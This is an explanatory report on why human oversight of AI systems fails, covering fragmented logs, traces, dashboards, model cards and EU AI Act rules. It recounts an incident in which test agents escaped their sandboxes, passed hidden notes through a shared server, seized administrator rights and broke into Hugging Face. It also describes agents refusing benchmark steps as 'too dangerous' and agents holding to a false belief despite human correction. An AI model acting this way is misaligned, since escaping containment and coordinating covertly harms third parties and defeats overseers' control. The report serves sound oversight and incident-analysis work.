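# Siloed logs, unclear dashboards and outdated model cards in the human oversight of AI systems

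## What does a reviewer need to know to oversee an AI system?

In human oversight of an AI system, people check how the system behaves and step in when it goes wrong. A reviewer is anyone with a duty to examine the system's behaviour or documents and to approve, question or stop it. Reviewers include a clerk who confirms an automated credit decision, an engineer who monitors running software, and an official who decides whether a product may go on sale. They seldom see the system directly, so they rely on logs the software recorded as it ran, dashboards that present those logs, and documentation the developers wrote before release. Oversight can fail even when the right information was on record, because another team held it, a cluttered dashboard or very long file hid it, or the document containing it described an older version of the system.

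Suppose an online furniture shop lets an AI agent (a model that plans, uses tools and acts on the results in a loop) handle refunds. A customer orders a lamp for €60 and a desk for €280. The lamp arrives broken, and she asks for a refund for the lamp only. The agent replies that it has refunded the lamp and that the desk is on its way. The desk never arrives, and she finds €340 in her bank account, the price of the whole order. She complains. A reviewer at the shop must find out what happened and decide whether to switch the agent off before other customers lose their orders too.

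The shop is invented, but a similar problem appeared in August 2026. *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, relays the complaint of a passenger who asked Delta Air Lines' AI assistant to cancel the outbound half of a round trip and keep the return. The assistant told her that the return flight was still booked, but the refund receipt she posted lists both flights and shows a refund of all 32,400 of her air miles. The message and the receipt plainly disagree, though the evidence is one customer's screenshots.

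### The records a reviewer works from

The shop's reviewer will probably start with a log, a time-ordered record that software writes of its own actions. The payment system's log shows a €340 refund at 14:02, and the warehouse's log shows a cancelled order at 14:03. She can learn what happened and when from these entries, but logs rarely record the reason.

To find out why the agent acted as it did, the reviewer needs the transcript, which is the full record of one AI run. It includes the prompts, outputs, tool calls and, if the company keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. The transcript usually comes from the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, passes on its tool calls and may request a person's approval. At the shop, the transcript might show that the agent had no tool for refunding a single item and used "cancel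 order" instead.

The transcript also records what the company promised. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

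Terms vary across the field. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partners, uses "log" for any record that an AI system leaves behind, including transcripts, and calls the harness a "scaffold". Its worked example shows what a transcript adds to a score. Agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of computer-security puzzles. When the researchers opened some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had given up halfway. A reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that these agents were unable to solve the puzzles.

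A trace is the linked record of one task across all the systems that took part in it. To build one, engineers have every system write a shared label, called a trace identifier, into its own log so that the entries can be joined later. With a trace, the shop's reviewer can follow the request from the customer's message to the agent's tool call, the payment and the cancellation, and find the step where a request about "the lamp" became one about "the order". The blogger who wrote up the Delta case had no trace and had to guess. He thought that either the assistant had asked to cancel the whole ticket or Delta's older systems had treated a narrower request that way. The two faults need different repairs, and only the first is a reason to stop the agent.

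A reviewer can check the dashboard to see whether the same thing is happening to other customers right now. The dashboard is a screen that summarises a system's state through charts, scores and alerts. It often includes results from an automated monitor, a program (in many cases itself an AI model) that scans logs or transcripts and flags some of them for a person.

The reviewer learns what to expect of the system from its documents. A model card is a short document on a model's intended use, training, test results and limits, which she can use to judge whether the model suits the job. A system card is a longer report that a laboratory publishes with a model, covering the tests and safeguards of the released system. She can use it to learn how the laboratory looked for dangerous behaviour and how it responded to what it found.

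Neither document covers the refund tool, because the shop built that itself. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation schemes and 22 empirical studies in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*. They point out that working products combine models with filters, outside software and user interfaces, and that a component may behave differently once it is part of the whole. A company therefore needs a description of its own system as well as its supplier's model card.

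The model card is the oldest of these AI documents still in wide use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages, like the datasheets that electronics makers supply with components. The immediate concern was bias. The researcher Joy Buolamwini had found that a commercial face-recognition system could not detect her face, and errors like this had come to light only after release. The card should therefore include test results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type, along with sections on intended use, data, ethical considerations and caveats. It also gives the model's version, so that readers can tell whether they have the latest model and match known bugs to the right one.

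The model card format is outdated in some respects. *EvalCards* (2025) argues that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes linking the reporting form to data from individual test runs and information about the benchmarks, with a different view for each type of reader.

### Three kinds of reviewer

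People with different jobs use these records. An operator watches the system live and can interrupt it. At the shop, this is a customer-service supervisor with the dashboard open on a second screen, who has perhaps a minute to decide whether a spike in refunds comes from a fault or a sale. An investigator reconstructs events afterwards. She has the complaint and may have days, but she has to work backwards from the outcome through systems she may never have seen. An auditor or approver judges mainly from documents. Examples are the shop's head of risk, who signed off the agent before launch, and an outside firm that examines it once a year.

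The literature's vocabulary is most developed for auditors. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation that uses evidence to measure a system against standards set beforehand. Internal auditors work for the organisation they audit, and outsiders rarely see their results. External auditors are more credible but depend on the information the organisation gives them. In the EU, some external auditors are "notified bodies", which a member state designates to check whether products comply with the law, largely by reviewing technical documents and procedures.

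One person may do all three jobs in a small company, but the distinction still matters because a record that serves one job can be useless for another. An operator with sixty seconds gets little from even a perfect trace, while an auditor who wants to know what the system could do last spring won't learn much from a clear dashboard. Documents have the same problem. Winecoff and Bogen find that technical reports on large models, which can run past fifty dense pages, suit researchers but are inaccessible to most other readers.

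### From an event to a sound decision

Between the moment the agent cancels the order and the moment someone makes a sensible decision about it, six things have to go right.

1. Something records the event. The payment system logs the €340, and the harness keeps the transcript.
2. The reviewer can find the record. She has to know that it exists and have permission to open it. If the payment log belongs to an outside company, she may have neither.
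3. She can join it to the other records of the same task. The transcript carries a conversation number and the payment log an order number. Without a shared label she must match them by time and amount, which is workable for one complaint and hopeless for ten thousand.
4. She can read it, in the time she has. Suppose the dashboard counts a conversation as "resolved" once the agent has sent its last message. The customer without a desk then appears among the day's successes.
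5. The record is still true. The document that the head of risk approved in March describes an agent that proposes refunds for a member of staff to confirm. In June the developers let it pay on its own.
6. Someone can act on it. The reviewer, or a person she can reach, needs the authority to stop the agent, and has to be willing to use it.

Siloed logs, which are held by separate teams, tools or companies and which no single reviewer can search or join, break the second and third steps. Unclear dashboards break the fourth, as do transcripts too long for anyone to read. Outdated documentation breaks the fifth because it either no longer describes the system in use or relies on tests that researchers have since discredited.

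The Delta case also shows signs of the last two steps. Delta announced its assistant in January 2025, and the first version mostly answered questions. View from the Wing reports that in 2026 the airline gave it the power to cancel trips. Anyone who judged the assistant by its original description would have thought this error impossible. When the passenger complained, staff reportedly told her they could not restore the flight, so noticing the error was not enough to fix it.

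Decent record-keeping at every stage can still produce poor oversight, because small weaknesses add up along such a chain. If each of the six steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would work only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>6</sup>). This figure is only an illustration, since real steps are not independent and nobody has measured these rates for a typical company.

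Reviewability means designing a system around the people who will later examine it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes the idea from English administrative law, under which courts examine the decisions of public bodies. Judges generally assess the process rather than the outcome, checking whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored what was irrelevant, and did not simply hand the decision to somebody else. Public bodies have no general legal duty to give reasons for their decisions.

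For software, this means a reviewer can check much of a system without understanding the inside of the model. She can check which factors the designers chose, what data they trained on, the inputs and output for this decision, and what people did with the output. Cobbe and her co-authors therefore want records from every stage, from commissioning and model building to use and later investigation. For the furniture shop, the minutes of the June meeting that widened the agent's powers would matter as much as the payment log.

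They want the company to keep information that is accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the person who will use it, rather than record everything, because indiscriminate records can hide as much as missing ones. They also warn that incomplete records can lead a reviewer to blame the wrong party. The shop's reviewer runs this risk if she has the transcript but not the payment log, since the agent is then the only suspect she can see.

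Two terms in their paper distinguish missing records from unusable ones. "Unwitting opacity" arises when the people who build or run a system never think to record some part of the process. "Inadvertent opacity", a term from earlier work on transparency, arises when the information exists but its readers cannot use it, because nobody considered what they needed. Missing records are a serious problem, but the remedy is fairly obvious, which is to start recording. Siloed logs, unclear dashboards and outdated model cards are harder to notice as problems, because the records exist and the company appears to have done its duty.

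Even researchers who read logs for a living miss things. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of how agents respond to harmful requests. Some of its error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which could reveal to a model that it was being tested. The path was in the logs from the start, but researchers noticed it only later.

### What EU law asks of human oversight

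According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treated human oversight as a critical element of AI governance in its 2019 principles. The EU's 2024 AI Act made it a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

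Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This is a requirement on the system's design, so a company cannot comply merely by writing a procedure for someone to check the output. AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has a separate guideline on the article and places it among the requirements for the system itself. The provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, which uses the system. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. In the refund case, Article 14 mostly concerns reading the records and acting on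 them. Other articles cover logging and technical documentation.

The article also names automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this goes far enough. They argue that the bias also depends on how a system looks and where people use it, which a rule focused on providers and awareness does not adequately address. They want technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI, and they would hold deployers accountable along with providers.

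The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The lawmakers said they postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were both behind schedule. A high-risk system already on the market before the date that applies to it comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. If such a system is meant for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design does not change.

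## How do an AI system's logs end up in separate places?

The request that led to the furniture shop's mistaken refund passed through software belonging to several teams and two outside companies. Each owner had set up its log for its own purposes, so no single log describes the whole refund. A model provider needs usage figures for billing, a payment company needs proof of where the money went, and a security team needs to know who logged in. None of these purposes requires a record that an outsider could later match with the others.

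### Six records of one refund

Suppose the shop rents its model from an outside provider, and a supervisor still has to approve refunds above €300. The harness sends the customer's message to the provider, and the model returns a request to call the "cancel order" tool. The harness requests the supervisor's approval and obtains a credential from the identity system, the software that controls who may log in to what. It then passes the call over the network to the shop's order server, which is a tool server, meaning that it carries out an agent's tool calls. The order server cancels the order and instructs the payment company to return €340. These steps leave at least six records, not counting the payment company's.

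| Record | Who holds it | What it leaves out | Kept for (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's transcript | The provider | What the tools did, beyond what the harness reported back | 30 days |
| Harness transcript | The shop's developers | What happened inside the tools, and sometimes the full chain of thought | 90 days |
| Tool server log | The order team | The customer's words, the model's reasons and often the details of the call | 1 year |
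| Identity system log | The security team | What the account did once it had access | 90 days |
| Network log | The infrastructure team or a cloud company | The content of the messages, which normally travel encrypted | 14 days |
| Approval record | Customer service | What the supervisor saw on her screen, and what the agent did next | 2 years |

Real retention periods vary with contracts, storage costs and accounting rules.

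The harness transcript is the fullest of the six records, but a reviewer can't rely on it alone. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares agents to operating systems and points out that an operating system's core writes the audit trail for the programs it runs. Agent software writes its own transcript, in files that the agent's tools can change. A reviewer therefore needs to check the transcript against an independent record, and the other five are the obvious candidates. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

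Tool server logs can leave out the details of an action. The order server might record only "cancel order, success", without the items in the request, so the reviewer can't tell whether the agent asked to cancel the lamp or everything. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls such an action "covered" but not "recoverable", and proposes a measure for each property. The action coverage rate measures whether the relevant actions appear in the log, and record fidelity measures whether each entry keeps enough fields for someone to reconstruct the action. A log with few details can score well on coverage and badly on fidelity, so a company that only counts logged actions may overrate its records.

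Even if all six records were good, each would hold only part of what happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm comes from a sequence: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, whom it consulted and where the command ran. At the shop, the supervisor's approval is in one system and the call she approved is in another. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) makes a similar point about conventional tracing, which follows a request from one service to the next. For an agent, the reviewer also needs to see how it reached its decision, including what the model read and any work it delegated.

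### Why the records do not join

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists "audit opacity" among the security threats to agents. In this threat, a team investigating an incident cannot establish which documents the agent read, which messages it sent or who had authorised it, because the logs are incomplete, have no common structure and sit in separate streams.

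The most obvious cause is the lack of a shared trace identifier. Each of the shop's six records uses its own labels, and a shared one helps only if every step preserves it. An older system may have no field for it, a repeated call may generate a new one, and a supplier's software may discard labels it does not recognise. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a log entry for each tool call that links the session, the agent's plan, the call and the digital token that permitted it. An investigator could then find which calls in a session used a given token after the plan had changed, provided all four pieces of information reached the log intact.

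Shared credentials hide who acted. Suppose the refund agent logs in to the order server as "service-refunds", an account that a nightly script and two members of staff also use. The log shows that "service-refunds" cancelled the order, but not which of the account's users did it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes two related problems. An agent may serve many people without recording which of them each task is for, or the company may never have linked the agent's identity to an accountable person. The report treats all three problems as gaps in a company's controls, since mature standards already provide the technology to fix them.

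When systems' clocks disagree, their combined logs can show events in the wrong order. The shop's logs put the refund at 14:02 and the cancellation at 14:03. But if the warehouse's clock runs two minutes fast, the cancellation happened at 14:01 and probably triggered the refund. The reviewer would then suspect the agent's choice of tool rather than the payment system. Logs that omit the time zone, or that record when an entry arrived instead of when the event happened, cause the same confusion. The model's account of the timing won't establish the true order, because the date reaches an agent only as text, as *Ring-0 by Default* notes.

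A complete record can develop gaps over time because its logs are kept for different periods. If the customer waits six weeks for her desk before she complains, the provider's transcript and the network log will already have been deleted under the retention periods in the table, and the harness transcript will have about seven weeks left before deletion. An auditor who visits once a year would find a full year's entries only in the order server's log and the approval record. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months for the automatic logs of high-risk systems, but only for logs under the company's control.

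Privacy rules conflict with the need for complete logs. A full record of the refund includes the customer's name, address and complaint, so the shop has good reason to restrict who can read it and to mask some fields. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measures such as encrypting selected fields and limiting access to stated purposes, but says more work is needed on logs that several companies must piece together. Masking can also remove the field needed to link two records. If the order team and the payment company each replace the customer's number with a code of their own, her identity is better protected, but they can no longer use that number to match their logs.

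Finally, a supplier's logs usually stay with the supplier unless the contract provides otherwise. The shop may get a monthly statement from the payment company and a usage bill from the model provider. If the shop wants more detail after an incident, it has to ask, and the supplier may refuse because the same log contains other customers' data. Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and the vendor that runs its agent as jointly deploying one agent. So an agent may look like a single system under the shop's authority while other companies hold part of its logs.

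### How small losses add up

Losses of trace identifiers compound along a chain, as failures do in the six steps from an event to a sound decision. Suppose an action crosses four links as it passes from the chat page to the harness, the order server, the payment company and the customer's bank. If each link keeps the identifier 95 per cent of the time, and losses at each link are independent, a reviewer can trace 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81 per cent, of actions end to end. At 80 per cent per link, the share falls to 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 per cent. To trace 95 per cent of actions end to end, the shop would need each link to keep the identifier about 98.7 per cent of the time.

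In practice the losses are probably clustered rather than independent. One old system might drop the identifier from every refund to a particular type of card, leaving the later links with nothing to pass on. At one extreme, all four links fail on the same actions, and the traceable share equals the success rate of a single link. At the other, no action fails at more than one link, and the losses add up.

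| Each link keeps the identifier | Losses never overlap | Losses are independent | Losses overlap completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 80% | 81% | 95% |
| 80% of the time | 20% | 41% | 80% |

Clustering of this kind raises the average but also means the untraceable actions have something in common. They may be retries, payments made by unusual methods or cases staff handled by hand, and investigators are more likely to need to trace these than a routine refund. A company that checks its tracing on a random sample of ordinary orders could get a reassuring figure and still be unable to trace the actions behind most of its complaints.

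### When agents hand work to one another

Each handover to another agent adds a link. If each of ten links is intact in 95 per cent of cases, again assuming the links are independent, the traceable share falls to about 60 per cent. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent arrangements into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, where one organisation governs every agent, that organisation can require all the agents to write compatible logs. But the plans, messages and decisions behind an outcome are still spread over several agents' transcripts. The report recommends logging the whole chain, including handovers and intermediate results. It also recommends giving every running copy of an agent its own persistent identifier, because two copies of the same model would otherwise look identical in the log.

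Logs need to cover the files that agents share as well as the messages between them. The report describes an episode in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which several agents share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as evidence that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The false belief spread through the file without any agent sending a message about it, so a log of messages alone would have missed the crucial step. A record of who created the file, and on what evidence, would have exposed the mistake.

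Better records and analysis can help find a decisive step that is hard to spot in a complete chain of actions. They can't help when harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions, because there is no decisive step to find. Reid and colleagues say that responsibility in such cases lies only with the participating agents as a group.

In federated governance, several organisations run agents under agreed rules, as on an online marketplace. Each keeps its own logs and identity system, and the participants must build a way to join these records if they want to combine them. The report gives the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit halfway through a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer's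 identity system would show a limit of $10,000, the agent's transcript would show $20,000, and the seller would have a record of a valid sale. All three records would be accurate, and only someone who could line them up by time would see the mistake.

The organisations can agree on common identities and a shared log, and each can sign its own entries cryptographically. A signature commits the signer to the entry's accuracy but does not prove that the event took place. Shared fields can also cause misunderstandings, since two companies may interpret "authorised" or "deadline" differently.

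In open environments, agents interact without a common authority over them. Nobody can require them to carry a verifiable identity, and an agent that has behaved badly can return under another name. A company may log every exchange in full and still not know who its agent dealt with. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could connect more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 people, according to the report.

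A company can be in a higher tier than it thinks. The furniture shop's case looks like singular governance because the shop governs its refund agent. But if the customer sends her own AI assistant to ask for the refund, the system includes an agent that the shop doesn't control, and the misunderstanding about the lamp may have begun in a transcript that the shop has no right to see.

### Log entries that nobody wrote

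A system writes a log entry only if its programmers included code to do so, and AI coding agents now do part of this programming. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests by coding agents with 3,276 by people in 81 popular open-source projects. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that others can review before accepting it. The study used text patterns to find logging statements in the changes. In a manual check of 380 samples, this method had 96 per cent precision and 94 per cent recall.

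Four projects had no logging changes. In 45 of the other 77 (58 per cent), agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did, and in 29 they changed it in a larger share. The overall gap was modest, with 941 of the agents' pull requests (21 per cent) touching logging, against 766 of the human ones (23 per cent). Where both groups added logs, agents wrote about 30 per cent more per thousand lines, but mostly because their changes were smaller. In large changes, the two groups added logs at nearly the same rate.

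The kind of entry may matter more for oversight. Agents recorded errors much as people did, but in about a quarter of the projects people made more use of informational entries, which note ordinary events such as a completed operation. The shop's refund was one of these ordinary events, because the order server did what the agent asked, so it would not have produced an error entry.

Telling the agents to write logs did not reliably help, though the evidence for this is thin. Only 61 of the 1,308 pull requests with visible instructions included any about logging. The reported 67 per cent failure rate appears to rest on 15 instructions in task descriptions, of which the agents followed five. They followed only three of the 36 requests to add logs in standing instruction files, but some agents may never have loaded those files. The paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as examples of the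 models behind the agents, and both are now several generations old.

Ouatiti and colleagues also describe people as "silent janitors", because humans made 72.5 per cent of the later edits to logging in agents' pull requests. Humans made 99.5 per cent of such edits in human pull requests, so the figure does not show that agents' logs need more human repair. The study gives some evidence of how often log entries get written, but it did not examine whether the entries carried a trace identifier, so it does not show whether anyone could join them.

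### What current tools record, and how common the problem is

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It found that existing methods record local activity well, including calls to models and tools, but record interactions between agents, or between an agent and another system, less consistently. Besides logging both ends of such an interaction, the record must preserve who took part and how they were related.

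Inputs, outputs and timings are easier to find than reasoning or permissions. Software can capture a tool call as it happens, but someone has to deliberately record what authorized it. Most methods collect data from inside the agent's software, which gives rich context but misses whatever happens outside it. A smaller group collects it at the boundary, through a gateway or the operating system. These methods capture outside activity but often don't show which agent or task it belonged to, and few methods combine the two approaches.

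The most mature open-source tools in the survey are those that record agents' activity. Tools that organise the records afterwards do not yet use a common format, and even a common format would not guarantee that entries from different sources mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues reviewed research and published tools, so their findings cover what the available methods capture, but not whether or how well companies use them.

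It is harder to say how many companies have siloed AI logs. The survey cites a 2026 report by the consulting firm Deloitte in which 74 per cent of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21 per cent had a mature governance model for them. That question covers governance in general, so a company's answer doesn't show whether its logs are siloed. In an independent study, *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in use. They observe that the literature often describes measures such as logging requirements abstractly, with little guidance on how to carry them out. Their sample, recruited largely through personal and professional contacts, is too small and selective to show how common siloed logs are.

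Incident reports are a poor substitute for such a survey. Reid and colleagues note that the main databases include failures only once they are public, and that companies have reputational reasons not to disclose the ones they discover themselves. A company that cannot reconstruct what its agent did may also never establish that an incident occurred, and so have nothing to report.

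## What happened when warning signs did not reach the people who could act?

Detailed public accounts of such failures are rare, but OpenAI has published one. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August with a timeline that dates many events to the minute. Staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the break-in, first more than six weeks earlier. The report is OpenAI's own account of its mistakes, names no staff, and gives far more detail about the agents' actions than about the reasons for human decisions.

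### From the first note to the restart

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that limited what they could reach. OpenAI had given many of them no internet access and no way to communicate with agents on other tasks. They fetched the software packages they needed from an internal server running a product called Artifactory. Many of them used the same login, so agents that were otherwise separate could read and write in the same place.

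On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that needed Google Drive files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent, which was missing a different file, left a note on the server asking any agent that had it to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly thanks to information from the board.

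At about that time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. The report doesn't identify the team or explain what it did next. The team knew that OpenAI's models were reaching the open internet, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the leaders of its incident response did. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes more broadly that OpenAI "knew" this in late May.

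The second sign came a month later, during a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. On 26 June agents in the run gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created accounts for themselves. The next day a security tool flagged a scan of the internal network for openings. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. They had apparently missed the new administrator accounts, since the first discovery of one in the report is dated 5 July.

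Heavy use by the agents brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. An alert the next day led to another investigation, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. The rebuild also wiped the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the report, describes this as a side effect.

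The leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not see the significance of the agents' communications at this point. OpenAI states that even the board's existence was "not apparent" to them. Axios reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), after a conference talk by OpenAI staff, that the company believed it had fixed the problem. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board, this time with messages hidden in folder names.

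### The week in which OpenAI did not know

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login tokens on the public internet and posted them to the board. From 11 to 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for anything that would help them pass ExploitGym. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may overstate the monitors' effectiveness, because OpenAI made the estimate after using the incident to improve their detection of this type of behaviour.

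Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected, so it had little reason to search its own systems for the intruder. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only a week after the breach. The evidence had been in the agents' transcripts all that time.

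At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool reported unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. The agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. The company therefore discovered its part in that breach through an alert about this separate activity. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had issued the alert.

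### How the two investigations became one

By 20 July OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked the company itself, while Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked but not by whom. No shared trace identifier connected the two companies' logs. The agents had also relayed much of their traffic through outside services, so the attack on Hugging Face did not simply come from an OpenAI address.

The first link between the agents and Hugging Face's incident was a set of credentials. The agents had used another person's account on an outside storage service to keep tools and stolen data. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files they preserved from this account, and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own incident. The agents therefore held credentials that Hugging Face knew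 an attacker had taken.

This left some room for doubt, since the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. But Hugging Face also reported that the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account had appeared in both companies' investigations. The hostname is probably the strongest of the three matches, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use a server inside OpenAI's research environment.

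Once the right people compared what they knew, they needed little time and no common log format. OpenAI made the connection the day after the alert, told Hugging Face immediately and disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July. But someone first had to suspect a connection. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname. If Hugging Face already had it on 17 July, exchanging technical details that day might have revealed the connection three days earlier.

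### Missing information or poor judgement?

Siloed information, with one team aware of the danger and the people in charge unaware of it, explains some of the decisions in the incident much better than others.

| Date | What the people involved knew | What they seem to have lacked | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were using the board and reaching the internet | A clear rule about whom to tell | Weak escalation |
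| 27 June | Agents were using the board and scanning the network | Knowledge of the administrator accounts, and perhaps of the May sighting | Judgement and weak escalation |
| 5 to 7 July | Agents had taken over the server | Knowledge of the board | Missing information, and judgement about the restart |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had suffered a breach | Any link to OpenAI's agents | Separate records at two companies |

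The May sighting is the best evidence for the diagnosis that information was siloed. If the leaders of the July response had known about it, they would probably have understood their problem differently. Rebuilding a server is a reasonable response to a security flaw in it, but does much less about agents that have learned to find one another and look for a way out. The model behind most of the intrusion had trained during the weeks when agents had access to the board and the internet, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. After the rebuild closed one route, agents found another within two days.

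The May team had already read the records and noticed the problem, but its finding did not reach the responders in July. The sources don't show that anyone in July lacked permission to open a log, or that the logs could not be joined. A better search tool would have helped only if a responder had thought to search for agents leaving each other notes. A shared list of strange behaviour in training runs might have helped OpenAI more, provided that responders had to check it before a restart.

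The June decision is harder to blame on silos. The responders had found the message board themselves, and they knew that the agents were using Artifactory to move around the network. OpenAI does not give their reasons for letting the run continue. They may have thought a network scan was part of the test, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack and many of the usual safeguards are switched off. They may also not have heard that agents had reached the internet in May, which would have been more alarming than a scan of an internal network. Even so, the responders could see that agents on separate tasks were communicating, and those agents should not have been communicating at all.

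Eight days later, the leaders of the July response did not know about the board that on-call staff had found in June. This was the second time the finding was lost, apparently within incident response rather than between research and security. OpenAI doesn't explain how this happened. The on-call staff may have filed a note that nobody reread, or closed the alert without telling their superiors.

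The leaders' judgement also played a part in the restart. They did not know about the board, but they knew that agents under test had seized control of a server, and they let the evaluations resume two days after learning this. In their favour, OpenAI had closed the known route to administrator rights, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed on 6 July. But these steps covered only the methods responders knew about, and the agents had just used one nobody had known about.

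OpenAI has partly moved away from the explanation that its leaders simply weren't told. The report concedes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's blog post from the same day says they "should have" and lists weaknesses in how staff responded to and escalated the early signs among the causes. OpenAI had an incident response plan before July, but it has since promised to specify which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop or restart a run, which suggests that the old plan left these points unclear. The report adds that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. An engineer who found agents passing notes in June may not have known whether this was a security breach, a research curiosity or a fault in the test.

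### Which staff knew?

Press reports on the Artifactory board do not answer this question. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) refers to "an internal team", as OpenAI does, and identifies nobody. Earlier coverage did not mention that staff had seen the board in May. Eastland's *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, which reported on a talk that two OpenAI employees gave on 5 August, described the message boards as undetected. This may be accurate for the first notes, which appeared two weeks before the team saw the board, but readers did not learn of the May sighting until the technical report came out three weeks later.

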